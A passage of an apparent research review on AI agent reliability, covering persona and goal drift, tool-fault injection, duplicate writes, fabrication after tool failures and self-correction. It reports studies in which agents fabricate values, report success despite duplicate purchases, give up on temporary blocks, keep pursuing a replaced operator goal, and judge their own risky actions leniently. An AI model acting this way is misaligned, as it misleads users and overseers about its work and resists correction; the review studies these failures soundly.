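Paul's case concerns what an agent calls itself, but a persona is also supposed to affect what the agent does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in fiction in *ANIMASK*. They stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through and had models play the main characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they removed the character's persona but kept the history, the character's name and location, and its factual memories. A judge model then rated the actions taken with and without the persona on a five-point scale, from yielding to crossing a line by force, threat or deception.

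The persona made surprisingly little difference. Among characters who could describe their personas accurately, it moved the action to a different point on the scale, one that suited the persona, in 16–18% of decisions for five of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figure was 7%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. In about three-quarters of decisions, the action the model chose without the persona already suited the character.

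Zhang and colleagues also interviewed the characters during the story. A character's score on questions about its traits did not predict how much the persona changed its decisions, with correlations between −0.22 and +0.09. One character, whose persona put her own supremacy above any moral restraint, fully affirmed this in every interview, but when the situation called for force, she backed down, as the same model did without the persona. An agent that describes its persona correctly may therefore still act much as it would without one.

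### Replacing a goal

Research on changing an agent's goal mid-task began with a gentler test, in which the prompt specified when the agent should switch. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), agents managed a fictional fund. Their lasting goal was to minimise emissions, but they had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The prompt never changed, so the agents had to notice for themselves when to return to the lasting goal.

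The researchers measured two kinds of drift. Drift through action is the difference between the share of available money an agent puts into stocks that fit its current goal and the share it puts in when it has pursued that goal from the start. If the shares are 60% and 80%, the drift is 0.2. Drift through inaction is how much more of the portfolio is still in the old goal's stocks at the end.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of trading for profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents more often drifted through inaction, buying the right new stocks but keeping the wrong old ones.

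Longer histories produced more drift, but apparently not because the prompt was further away. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own turns with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced turns. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier turns. The second test supports this less than it appears to, because an agent that copied random strings could not trade and so received the maximum drift score. Most of the correlations behind the argument were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

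Menon and colleagues went further by rewriting the prompt itself. Their agents traded for profit for 15 quarters, after which the researchers changed the system prompt to demand low emissions and ran 10 more. They scored drift from the original profit goal at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (P − E) / T

where P is the money in profitable stocks, E the money in low-emission stocks and T the total budget. If the agent invests everything, this is just the share in low-emission stocks. An agent counted as having adopted the new goal if its average over the last 10 quarters was above 0.8.

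The GPT models and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably switched, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch. In one failed run, the Claude agent ranked its stocks by growth, noted that it already owned the top three, and bought more of two of them. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. The researchers ran these tests between December 2025 and February 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

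Messages sent by the simulation may also have contributed to these failures. In each phase, they pressed the agent to abandon its current goal, so after the switch they pushed it towards profit, as the old transcript did. Running the second phase without these messages would show how much the transcript contributes.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In a test with a scripted switch back to profit, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and identified two holdings as severe underperformers, but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing investments. They had added this requirement because agents under the older prompt often seemed to endorse the goal without fully acting on it.

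### Adding an instruction beside the old one

Keeping the old goal and adding a competing one nearly reversed the ranking for some models. Menon and colleagues kept the profit goal in the system prompt and added a user message directly after it asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B, which had not adapted to a rewritten prompt, followed the system prompt next most often. The Gemini models, which had adapted to the rewritten prompt at once, mostly followed the user.

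Rewriting the system prompt tests whether the model will depart from its own past actions, while adding a competing message tests whose instructions it prioritizes. A tester who wants to know whether an operator can redirect a running agent should therefore make the change where the operator would.

In ordinary use, a change of plan usually comes from the user, and the withdrawn request stays in the transcript. Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) built *AgentChangeBench*, a set of 2,835 customer-service task sequences with such changes, and measured how long agents took to adapt. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents on web tasks in which the user adds to, revises or retracts a request that the agent may already have acted on. All six models it tested had difficulty adapting.

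*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leaving old requests in the record lowers performance. Average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as dialogues contained more withdrawn information. Eight models also fully solved fewer tasks when they had to work out the final request from a changing conversation than when they received it in one message. On another set of tasks, listing the requirements still in force before the model answers raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467, so part of the difficulty is working out which instructions still apply.

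### Switching personality within a conversation

In *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026) used an added prompt to reverse a model's personality. They told Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles images and text, to be high or low on one of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits. After one round of conversation, they added a prompt asking for the opposite, then gave the model a standard questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

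The new personality took hold, but less strongly than when the model was given it from the start. A model told from the start to be low in openness scored 1.0 on that trait, while one told first to be high and then low scored 2.3. The score without any personality prompt was 4.0. Jia and colleagues conclude that the earlier personality still had some influence. But they appended the second prompt without deleting the first, so this influence could come from the old instruction, the reply written under it, or both. Deleting the old prompt and keeping the reply would distinguish these.

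On one measure of visual accuracy in the image questions, the model scored 40.6 with no personality prompt, 14.1 when told to be highly extraverted and 23.9 when told to be introverted. After a switch from introverted to extraverted it scored 29.9, higher than with either personality alone, so these results also don't look like a simple blend of the two. The two prompts may have partly cancelled each other out.

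Replacing the entire prompt does not remove what training put into the weights. *More Than Just Style* (2026) tested models trained to prefer either "thinking" or "feeling", two categories from a popular personality test, and then prompted them to be the opposite. The prompt changed their behaviour substantially, but the trained preference still affected some decisions. Under a thinking prompt, a model trained towards feeling kept its choice in one example and reversed it in another.

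### How long a role outlasts its prompt

How long a transcript keeps an agent in a role varies between experiments. Paul's persona survived one turn after a conversation about Paul and usually failed after one heartbeat. The trading agents that missed their new goal were still pursuing the old one 10 quarters later. The difference probably depends on how much of the transcript supports the role. Fifteen quarters of buying profitable stocks give an agent a clear example to follow, while the automated check and code word in a heartbeat contain almost no information about Paul.

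A role can also fade if nothing restates it. *ANIMASK* includes full replays in which GPT-5.5 played the characters without personas. At first, the model worked out who a character was from the setting and earlier scenes, but its answers matched the original persona less and less as the transcript grew. When every request included the persona, the match stayed steady to the end.

A transcript can also change a model's default manner of speaking, even when the system prompt stays the same. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a long coding session at 12 points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language. They compared the answers with the same model's answers after meaningless filler of the same length. For example, a model might say it has no preferences after filler, but name Python and explain why after real coding work. On a scale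 from 0 to 3 for how closely the answers kept to the usual assistant manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the coding session.

Across 57 sessions, this shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from an unrelated session had similar effects, so the cause seems to be coding work in general rather than a particular shared history. The size of the effect is uncertain, because judge models from five families disagreed even about the direction of the average change for Claude Sonnet 5.

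A short reminder, inserted once, brought most models back to the usual manner. Part of it told the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the answers the judge checked for. Restating other instructions worked as well, so Ding and colleagues regard the reminder as a general reset rather than a cure for drift.

Throughout these coding sessions, the models' manner changed, but their answers about their identity hardly did. In Paul's case, the manner recovered but the identity did not. A tester who checks only one can miss a change in the other, and the interviews in *ANIMASK* show that neither check can replace checking what the agent does.

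Ordinary conversation is particularly weak evidence of continuity because it rarely requires an agent to say who it is. Software can also hide the remaining signs of a failure. Paul's harness discarded any reply that contained only the heartbeat code word and trimmed the code word from the end of longer replies. By Fraile Navarro's count, 9 of the 37 failed replies would never have reached the user, and 19 others would have arrived without the code word that identified them as failures. The fault was visible only in the request log, where the system prompt had shrunk by 17,176 characters.

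## Experiments that inject faults into tool results

A failing tool often returns an error message, whereas a changed system prompt leaves no sign in the transcript. A loud fault produces an error the agent can read, such as a timeout on a flight search. A quiet fault is a well-formed but wrong result, such as the false fare of $139.

Faults also differ in how long they last and what they corrupt. A transient fault goes away if the agent retries, while a permanent fault stays. The tester can corrupt a tool's result, the arguments in the agent's request, or the agent's information about whether a write took effect. A write is any action that changes something outside the conversation, such as buying a ticket.

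| Fault | Example in the airline task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loud, transient | The flight search times out once | Search again |
| Loud, permanent | The flight search no longer exists | Use another tool or tell the traveller |
| Quiet, transient | One search returns $139 | Doubt the fare and search again |
| Quiet, permanent | Every search returns $139 | Doubt the fare and find other evidence |
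| Wrong argument | The agent asks for 17 May, but the tool searches a date in November | Spot the wrong date and repeat the request |
| Uncertain write | A purchase goes through, but no confirmation arrives | Look for a ticket before buying again |

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, point out that retrying helps with a timeout but not with stale data or a plausible wrong answer. On their benchmark of 100 tasks, a controller that chose its remedy based on the apparent fault succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for one that only retried.

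### Noticing, changing plan, recovering and repeating

An agent that misses a fault gets the same success score as one that notices it but can't work around it. Kraishan therefore scored four outcomes separately in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, published in October 2026. An agent noticed a fault if it treated the result as a problem in its next message. It changed plan if it used a different tool or different arguments in its next action. It recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. It repeated itself if it called the same tool at least three times in a row.

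The experiment used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools are working code with persistent state. The tasks included booking travel, trading shares and managing files. Kraishan tested six models, a reasoning version and an ordinary version from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Across 1,920 trials, Kraishan injected a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, or made no change. The wrong values included numbers changed by 20 to 60% and lists with one item removed.

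| Condition | Noticed | Recovered | Same tool three or more times | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults, such as timeouts, and 58.8% of the quiet ones, such as wrong values. Timeouts and wrong values appeared at the same median step, so timing doesn't explain the gap.

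The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong with the result, so some of the apparent noticing would have happened anyway. Signal detection theory allows for this with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means agents report problems just as often with a fault as without one. Kraishan doesn't calculate d′, but the published rates give 1.36 + 0.62, or about 2.0, for loud faults and 0.22 + 0.62, or about 0.8, for quiet ones.

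These values are rough because 26.8% isn't purely a false-alarm rate. The environments also produce genuine errors, such as failed logins. Kraishan excluded fault-free trials in which the judged call had failed, but an agent may still have been commenting on an earlier error. If the true false-alarm rate were 15%, the two values would be about 2.4 and 1.3. The difference would stay at 1.1 because both calculations subtract the same false-alarm term.

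The 58.8% probably includes quiet faults that agents had no way to detect, as well as ones they overlooked. An agent that sees a list for the first time can't know that an item is missing unless something else in the task contradicts the list.

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. After the other faults, about 60% of runs ended in the same state as the comparison run, close to the 63.3% for pairs of fault-free runs. This measure may overstate recovery from the wrong values, because the environment itself stayed correct and an agent could tell the user something false and still count as having recovered.

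Across all fault types, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. Within a single fault type, though, they recovered more often when they noticed it. This association weakened once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, so it may partly reflect that some models are better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

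Most of the repeated calls used new arguments. Agents made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of trials with a fault. A tester who treats repeated use of a tool as a sign that the agent is stuck will therefore also count many sensible retries.

Across 450 matched pairs, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, with a 95% interval from −9.3 to +4.5, so the extra changes brought no measurable gain. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, at 67.5% for the reasoning model against 84.0% for the ordinary one. Kraishan could count only what agents wrote, so a reasoning model that dealt with a problem without mentioning it would score as not noticing.

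### Faults with another way round

All of Kraishan's faults were transient. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations of loud or quiet and transient or permanent faults. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools. Each task had one or more valid routes, all of which they listed in advance. Where tools were interchangeable, the fault hit whichever one the agent tried first, so the agent couldn't avoid it by luck.

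An agent counted as recovering if it retried the call after a transient fault, took another route, or stopped when no route remained. When the prompt warned of tool failures, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of transient loud faults but from about 28% of transient quiet ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for loud faults and about 18% for quiet ones. The gap is smaller for permanent faults partly because recovery from the loud ones was already poor.

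Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when there was no fault, 49% when one call returned an error and under 6% when one call returned a wrong result. Wrong values did far less harm in Kraishan's experiment, probably largely because the designs differed. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, one tool's output feeds the next, so a wrong value spreads. They also required a recognised recovery strategy, whereas Kraishan compared the final states of environments that the wrong values had not altered.

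Zhu and colleagues argue that larger models improve less at recovering from faults than at completing fault-free tasks. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. This is weak evidence of a trend because the sample is small and the models also differ in developer and training.

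*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) injects faults at random, which resembles an unreliable network more closely but gives each agent a different set of faults. The tests used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and checked the final state of simulated bookings, orders and support tickets. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts alone, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 93.75% with rate limits, which temporarily refuse requests from a client that has sent too many.

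Aayush Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, because success was 2.5 percentage points lower with them than with a mixture of faults. With 80 runs per condition, that is a difference of two runs. Agents using a simple loop of reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. This gap could also easily have arisen by chance.

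### Faults in the request and in the model

A tool can also work correctly on the wrong request. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) let a model write its first tool call, then changed one argument before the call ran. The change might replace London with Manchester or move a date by 180 days. The agent could discover the change only from the result.

Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs from seven older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini, with the same model and task in each pair. The changed argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call was malformed, errors rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Those pairs were selected by what happened after the change, so the second comparison describes those runs but isn't a clean causal estimate. Of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong,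 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

Gurram's results depended heavily on the scoring method. The main results come from a program that checked the calls and compared the reported values with the correct ones. On the same pairs, a panel of three language models found an increase in errors of only 2.5 points. The panel compared each answer with a reference text that described the task without giving the correct value, so a temperature for the wrong city could pass. Gurram used such judges in an earlier version of the paper and has since withdrawn several of that version's claims.

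Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so its increase of only 0.6 points doesn't show that it resists the fault. It wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. The model was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the fault, which left few correct answers for the fault to change.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied faults in the model itself and left the tools intact. They flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The damage lasted for the whole run, so the agent had to recover using the damaged model. They made 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault.

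Some damaged agents could still repair their mistakes. After a malformed tool call, Qwen3.6-27B completed the task in 24% of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 26% and Granite4.1-30B in 3%. The agents that recovered either saw that nothing had changed and tried again, or compared the call with the tool's description and corrected it. No agent recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit, because the benchmark ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. Output rose by 38% overall, and token storms produced 96% of the increase.

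Other hardware faults had no obvious symptoms. The agent still wrote fluently and made valid calls, but with a wrong amount or an unjustified change to a payment. Rubey and colleagues replayed one such fault across a whole benchmark of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, while success on the ordinary tasks barely changed. They chose this fault because it had already caused a security failure, so the result shows that a fault can make an agent more vulnerable to attack, but not how often faults do so.

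### When trying again does harm

Retrying is safe only if the failed request had no effect or repeating it makes no difference. If a ticket purchase times out, the request may have been lost, gone through without a confirmation, or still be on its way. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, so it shouldn't confuse "no response" with "no effect", as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) puts it. Moving the *τ-bench* traveller's booking to 17 May twice still leaves one booking, but buying a ticket twice leaves the traveller with two.

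Services can partly prevent retries from duplicating writes. In *UndoBench* (2026), simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated all 400 writes in the workflows without protection. It duplicated none in another workflow, because the database rejected a second copy of the same change.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether better models avoid duplicate writes. Li ran nine recent models on six simulated services and kept a ledger of everything that took effect, including duplicates that an agent later reversed. When a write had gone through but the confirmation was missing, the frontier models checked before retrying and duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs, while weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and the frontier models created a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request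 twice, the figure was 74%.

More careful checking can't remove this problem, as Li proves by comparing two situations. Suppose a purchase times out at time t₀.

1. In the first situation, the request is gone for good. An agent that always completes the task must send it again by some time t₀ + T.
2. In the second, the original request takes effect late, at t₀ + δ, and a purchase takes a further time λ to show up in a check.
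3. If δ is greater than T + λ, every check gives the same answer in both situations until the agent sends the request again.
4. The agent therefore sends it again in the second situation too. The original then takes effect, and the traveller has two tickets.

If the agent knows that a request never takes longer than Δ, it can wait for Δ + λ, check once and then decide whether to retry. Few services publish such a limit. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label the agent sends with a request and reuses when it retries. The service acts on each key only once. When Li made every write accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

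Preventing duplicate actions does not establish whether an action worked. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed saved model responses through several versions of an agent's software and interrupted the runs. The full version repeated none of 200 actions, while each simpler version repeated 117. Xu then switched off the step that checks the target system after a crash to find out what happened. The software still repeated no actions, but it could not confirm any of the 100 that had gone through before the crash.

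Persistence is therefore a poor measure of recovery. An agent that buys a second ticket has kept going, obtained a ticket and probably reported success. Li's agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates. *RetryBench* (2026) is stricter and counts an unjustified retry as an error even if no duplicate follows.

Agents can also fail by giving up too early, and advice can cause this. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) had agents file reports in a working installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. If an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it received either a neutral offer of another turn or a list of the missing steps with advice. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 65.7% of runs with the neutral message and 57.4% with the advice. In all 20 cases where only the neutral run succeeded, the obstacle was a rate limit of one or five seconds, and the advised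 agent made no further calls and reported that it couldn't finish.

The advice was to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked, which may have led agents to treat a short wait as a permanent block. It also hurt a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In a separate experiment with 215 pairs of runs, the advised run did worse in 17 pairs and better in none. In all 17, the server had rejected several requests in a row.

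### Error messages and content

Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error channel than to what a tool returns. Agents noticed three very different loud faults almost equally often, which fits this conclusion. But unlike the loud faults, Kraishan's quiet faults both lack an error message and supply plausible data, and either difference could explain why agents miss them.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, come closer to separating the two. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files and databases, injected nine kinds of fault, and compared each final answer with the truth. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, even if the agent did not intend to deceive. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

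In a further experiment, they kept the faulty call the same and varied only what it returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents handled empty results almost as well as messages saying the data was unavailable. An empty result contains no error message, so agents that responded only to errors should have handled it about as badly as partial data. Agents do respond when content is plainly missing, but they mostly fail to question wrong content that looks complete. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none where the tool said the data was unavailable, while the rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 37% and 33%.

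Whether a tool explicitly signals failure also matters. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) used only unusable results and left agents no other way to get the answer. In that study, the presence of a failure signal had a larger effect than the choice of agent-framework prompt. A fuller test would return both right and wrong values, each with and without an error message. An agent that relies on error messages would reject a correct fare marked as an error and accept a wrong fare with no mark. The wording and placement of the message may also affect the result.

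When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, although the share of correct answers stayed the same. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice faults less often. But Kraishan compared separate versions of a model and scored what they said right after the fault, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without reasoning and scored their final answers. Reasoning could make an agent more cautious in its final answer without making it more likely to mention a fault.

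Instructions to be careful have had mixed results. When Kraishan told two models to check every tool result, they noticed 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data, fabrication fell overall but not when the tool returned partial data, presumably because the agents didn't know that anything was missing. The warning used by Zhu and colleagues worked much better, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate after a transient quiet fault from about 7% to 43%. But their prompt also explained how to recover, and some of their faults may have been easier to spot, since their example of a quiet fault is a negative stock count.

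A prompt can also make an agent too distrustful of tool results. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of runs with a silent fault. A self-verification prompt cut this to 2.5%, but it also lowered accuracy in runs without a fault from 98.6% to 29.2%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the agent rejecting more results, whether or not they are correct. A tester who measures only the runs with faults would miss the drop in accuracy.

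Stronger models don't necessarily catch more of these faults. Seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse. Two smaller versions, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, were wrong in 62.3% and 59.0% of runs. Recent models handle loud faults much better. In later tests by Sachin Gupta, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case with a recorded outcome, even without advice.

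None of these quiet-fault experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2, so it's unclear whether the newest models still accept plausible wrong results as readily. The GPT-5.6 figures also don't show how much of the failure better judgement could prevent, because a wrong count could mean either that the model ignored evidence of the fault or that it had none.

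## Experiments that present the same error as the agent's own or as someone else's

Some errors in an agent's record come from faulty tools, but many are the agent's own, such as a misquoted fare. Researchers have compared how often models correct the same error depending on whether it is presented as their own or someone else's.

### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) makes this comparison with 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length before answering. Tsui put a wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. There are three tests. The easiest contains mistakes such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the other two contain mistakes in worked solutions to maths problems. The table gives the average share of errors the models corrected.

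| Test | Items | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in the model's own turn / correction rate in the user's message)

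A model that corrects 88% of errors from the user but 18% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of about 80%, because its correction rate is about 80% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Tsui tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 separately, and their blind spots averaged about 52% and 41%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so in most cases the models could correct the error but did not do so without that cue.

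The two conditions differ in the error's position as well as its speaker. The model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own turn, it continues a reply that already contains an answer and may stop there. Part of the gap could come from this difference in position, and part of the effect of "Wait" could come from keeping the reply going.

A model can also have almost no blind spot and still leave many errors uncorrected. In the harder maths test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, corrected 49.1% of the user's errors and 48.9% of the errors in its own turn.

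### Inserted errors and natural ones

Because Tsui inserted the errors, the 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models fail to correct mistakes they actually make. Tsui also collected natural errors from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and showed them to the same models as if the user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught. But it also suggests that the models left most natural errors uncorrected mainly because they lacked the ability to fix them, since attributing the errors to the user rarely helped. This is to be expected, because models tend to make mistakes on problems they find hard.

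Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got worse results with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models could tell that a train of thought about an unrelated question was unhelpful when it was shown to them. When the researchers inserted the same text into the models' own reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply because the models tended to carry on with the wrong question. With short irrelevant passages, larger models recovered no better than smaller ones, and often worse.

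Yang and colleagues inserted whole trains of thought, some of which ended in a final answer, while many of Tsui's errors were single mistakes. The models Yang and colleagues tested also struggled to identify incorrect reasoning when asked about it directly, so their failure to recover from it is partly due to a limited ability to recognize it.

Text that a model wrote itself may affect it differently from text inserted under its name. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models rated the same action more leniently when it was in their own earlier turn than when the user presented it. This leniency was strongest for actions the model had just generated and often weak or absent for actions inserted into its turn. Telling the model "you wrote this" made little difference, and a larger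 reasoning budget did not reliably reduce the leniency.

Inserted text with the same speaker label produced less leniency, so something else about the model's own output must contribute. Khullar and colleagues also asked explicitly for a rating, which prompts the model to evaluate the text, whereas Tsui mostly measured whether a model would start correcting unprompted. Their results are therefore compatible with Tsui's large effects with inserted errors, but they show that a test with inserted text can underestimate how leniently an agent judges its own work.

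### One false claim under several labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested speaker labels in agents more directly. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the agent's reasoning as if the agent had just thought it. They let the agent continue for two turns and kept only the tasks where it did not correct the claim. They then asked the agent to check its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result.

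In the baseline condition, the agent received only this instruction. In the other conditions, it first received an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in a memory block, followed by the same instruction. The researchers call this role relabeling. Another version of the user message began with "Wait".

The tests covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 items in each. A judge model counted a response as a correction only if the agent explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows eight of the combinations.

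| Model and task | Audit only | User message | Tool result | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 66.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 90.0% |
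| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, maths | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, maths | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

At least one external label significantly raised explicit correction in 10 of the 12 combinations, or 9 after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The best label in each of those 10 raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. No label was best in every combination, but memory entries usually worked best for maths and user messages for logic.

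Results for the reasoning models were mixed. The gains for gpt-oss-20B were not significant, partly because it already corrected most claims after the audit instruction alone. Qwen3-30B gained 30 points from the memory-entry label but nothing from the others. DeepSeek-R1 corrected the claim in all 57 trials, including those without a relabeled copy, so relabeling could not improve its score.

### What relabeling changes besides the speaker

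In the external conditions, the agent sees a second copy of the claim, which could hint at where to look. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on maths by placing the second copy inside the agent's own reasoning. Explicit correction rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, compared with 70.0% for the memory entry. A second copy alone therefore doesn't explain the result, at least for this model and task.

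But the original false claim stays in the agent's reasoning in every condition. An agent that replies "the memory says 96, which is wrong" counts as correcting the claim, although it may only be rejecting the memory entry, so the score can rise even if the agent is no more willing to say its own reasoning was wrong.

The researchers also varied how they marked off the second copy, again only with Qwen2.5-72B on maths.

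| Presentation of the second copy | Explicit correction |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| Plain brackets | 33.3% |
| The prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| A neutral pair of tags | 40.0% |
| A system message with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| A system message with a "note" tag | 50.0% |
| A system message with a "retrieved" tag | 63.3% |
| A system message with a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the last 30 points, from neutral tags to the memory entry, to the role label, but that step also changes the word in the tag. A system message with a nonsense tag did no better than plain brackets, so the word "memory" seems to matter more than the system role. The ordinary user message reached 43.3%, one more item out of 30 than the neutral tags. For this model, much of the gain seems to come from presenting the claim as a separate item and describing it as retrieved. The other models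 might respond differently, since Llama-3.3-70B gained 60 points from a user message with no tag.

The memory entry's advantage also depends on the audit's wording. Across five versions of the instruction, it ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points on the same tasks, and the main experiment used the version with the largest advantage. Warning the agent that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, without relabeling the claim, lowered explicit correction to 3.3%.

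Explicit correction also doesn't reliably predict whether the agent gets the right answer. After the audit instruction alone, Llama-3.3-70B never identified the false claim but still answered correctly in 70.0% of cases. With the tool result, it identified the claim in 3.3% of cases and answered correctly in 86.7%. With the memory entry, it identified the claim in 86.7% of cases but answered correctly in 56.7%. None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant, though a test with 30 items could easily miss a real change of 10 or 15 points. Relabeling therefore makes errors more visible in a log, but there is no good evidence that it makes agents more accurate.

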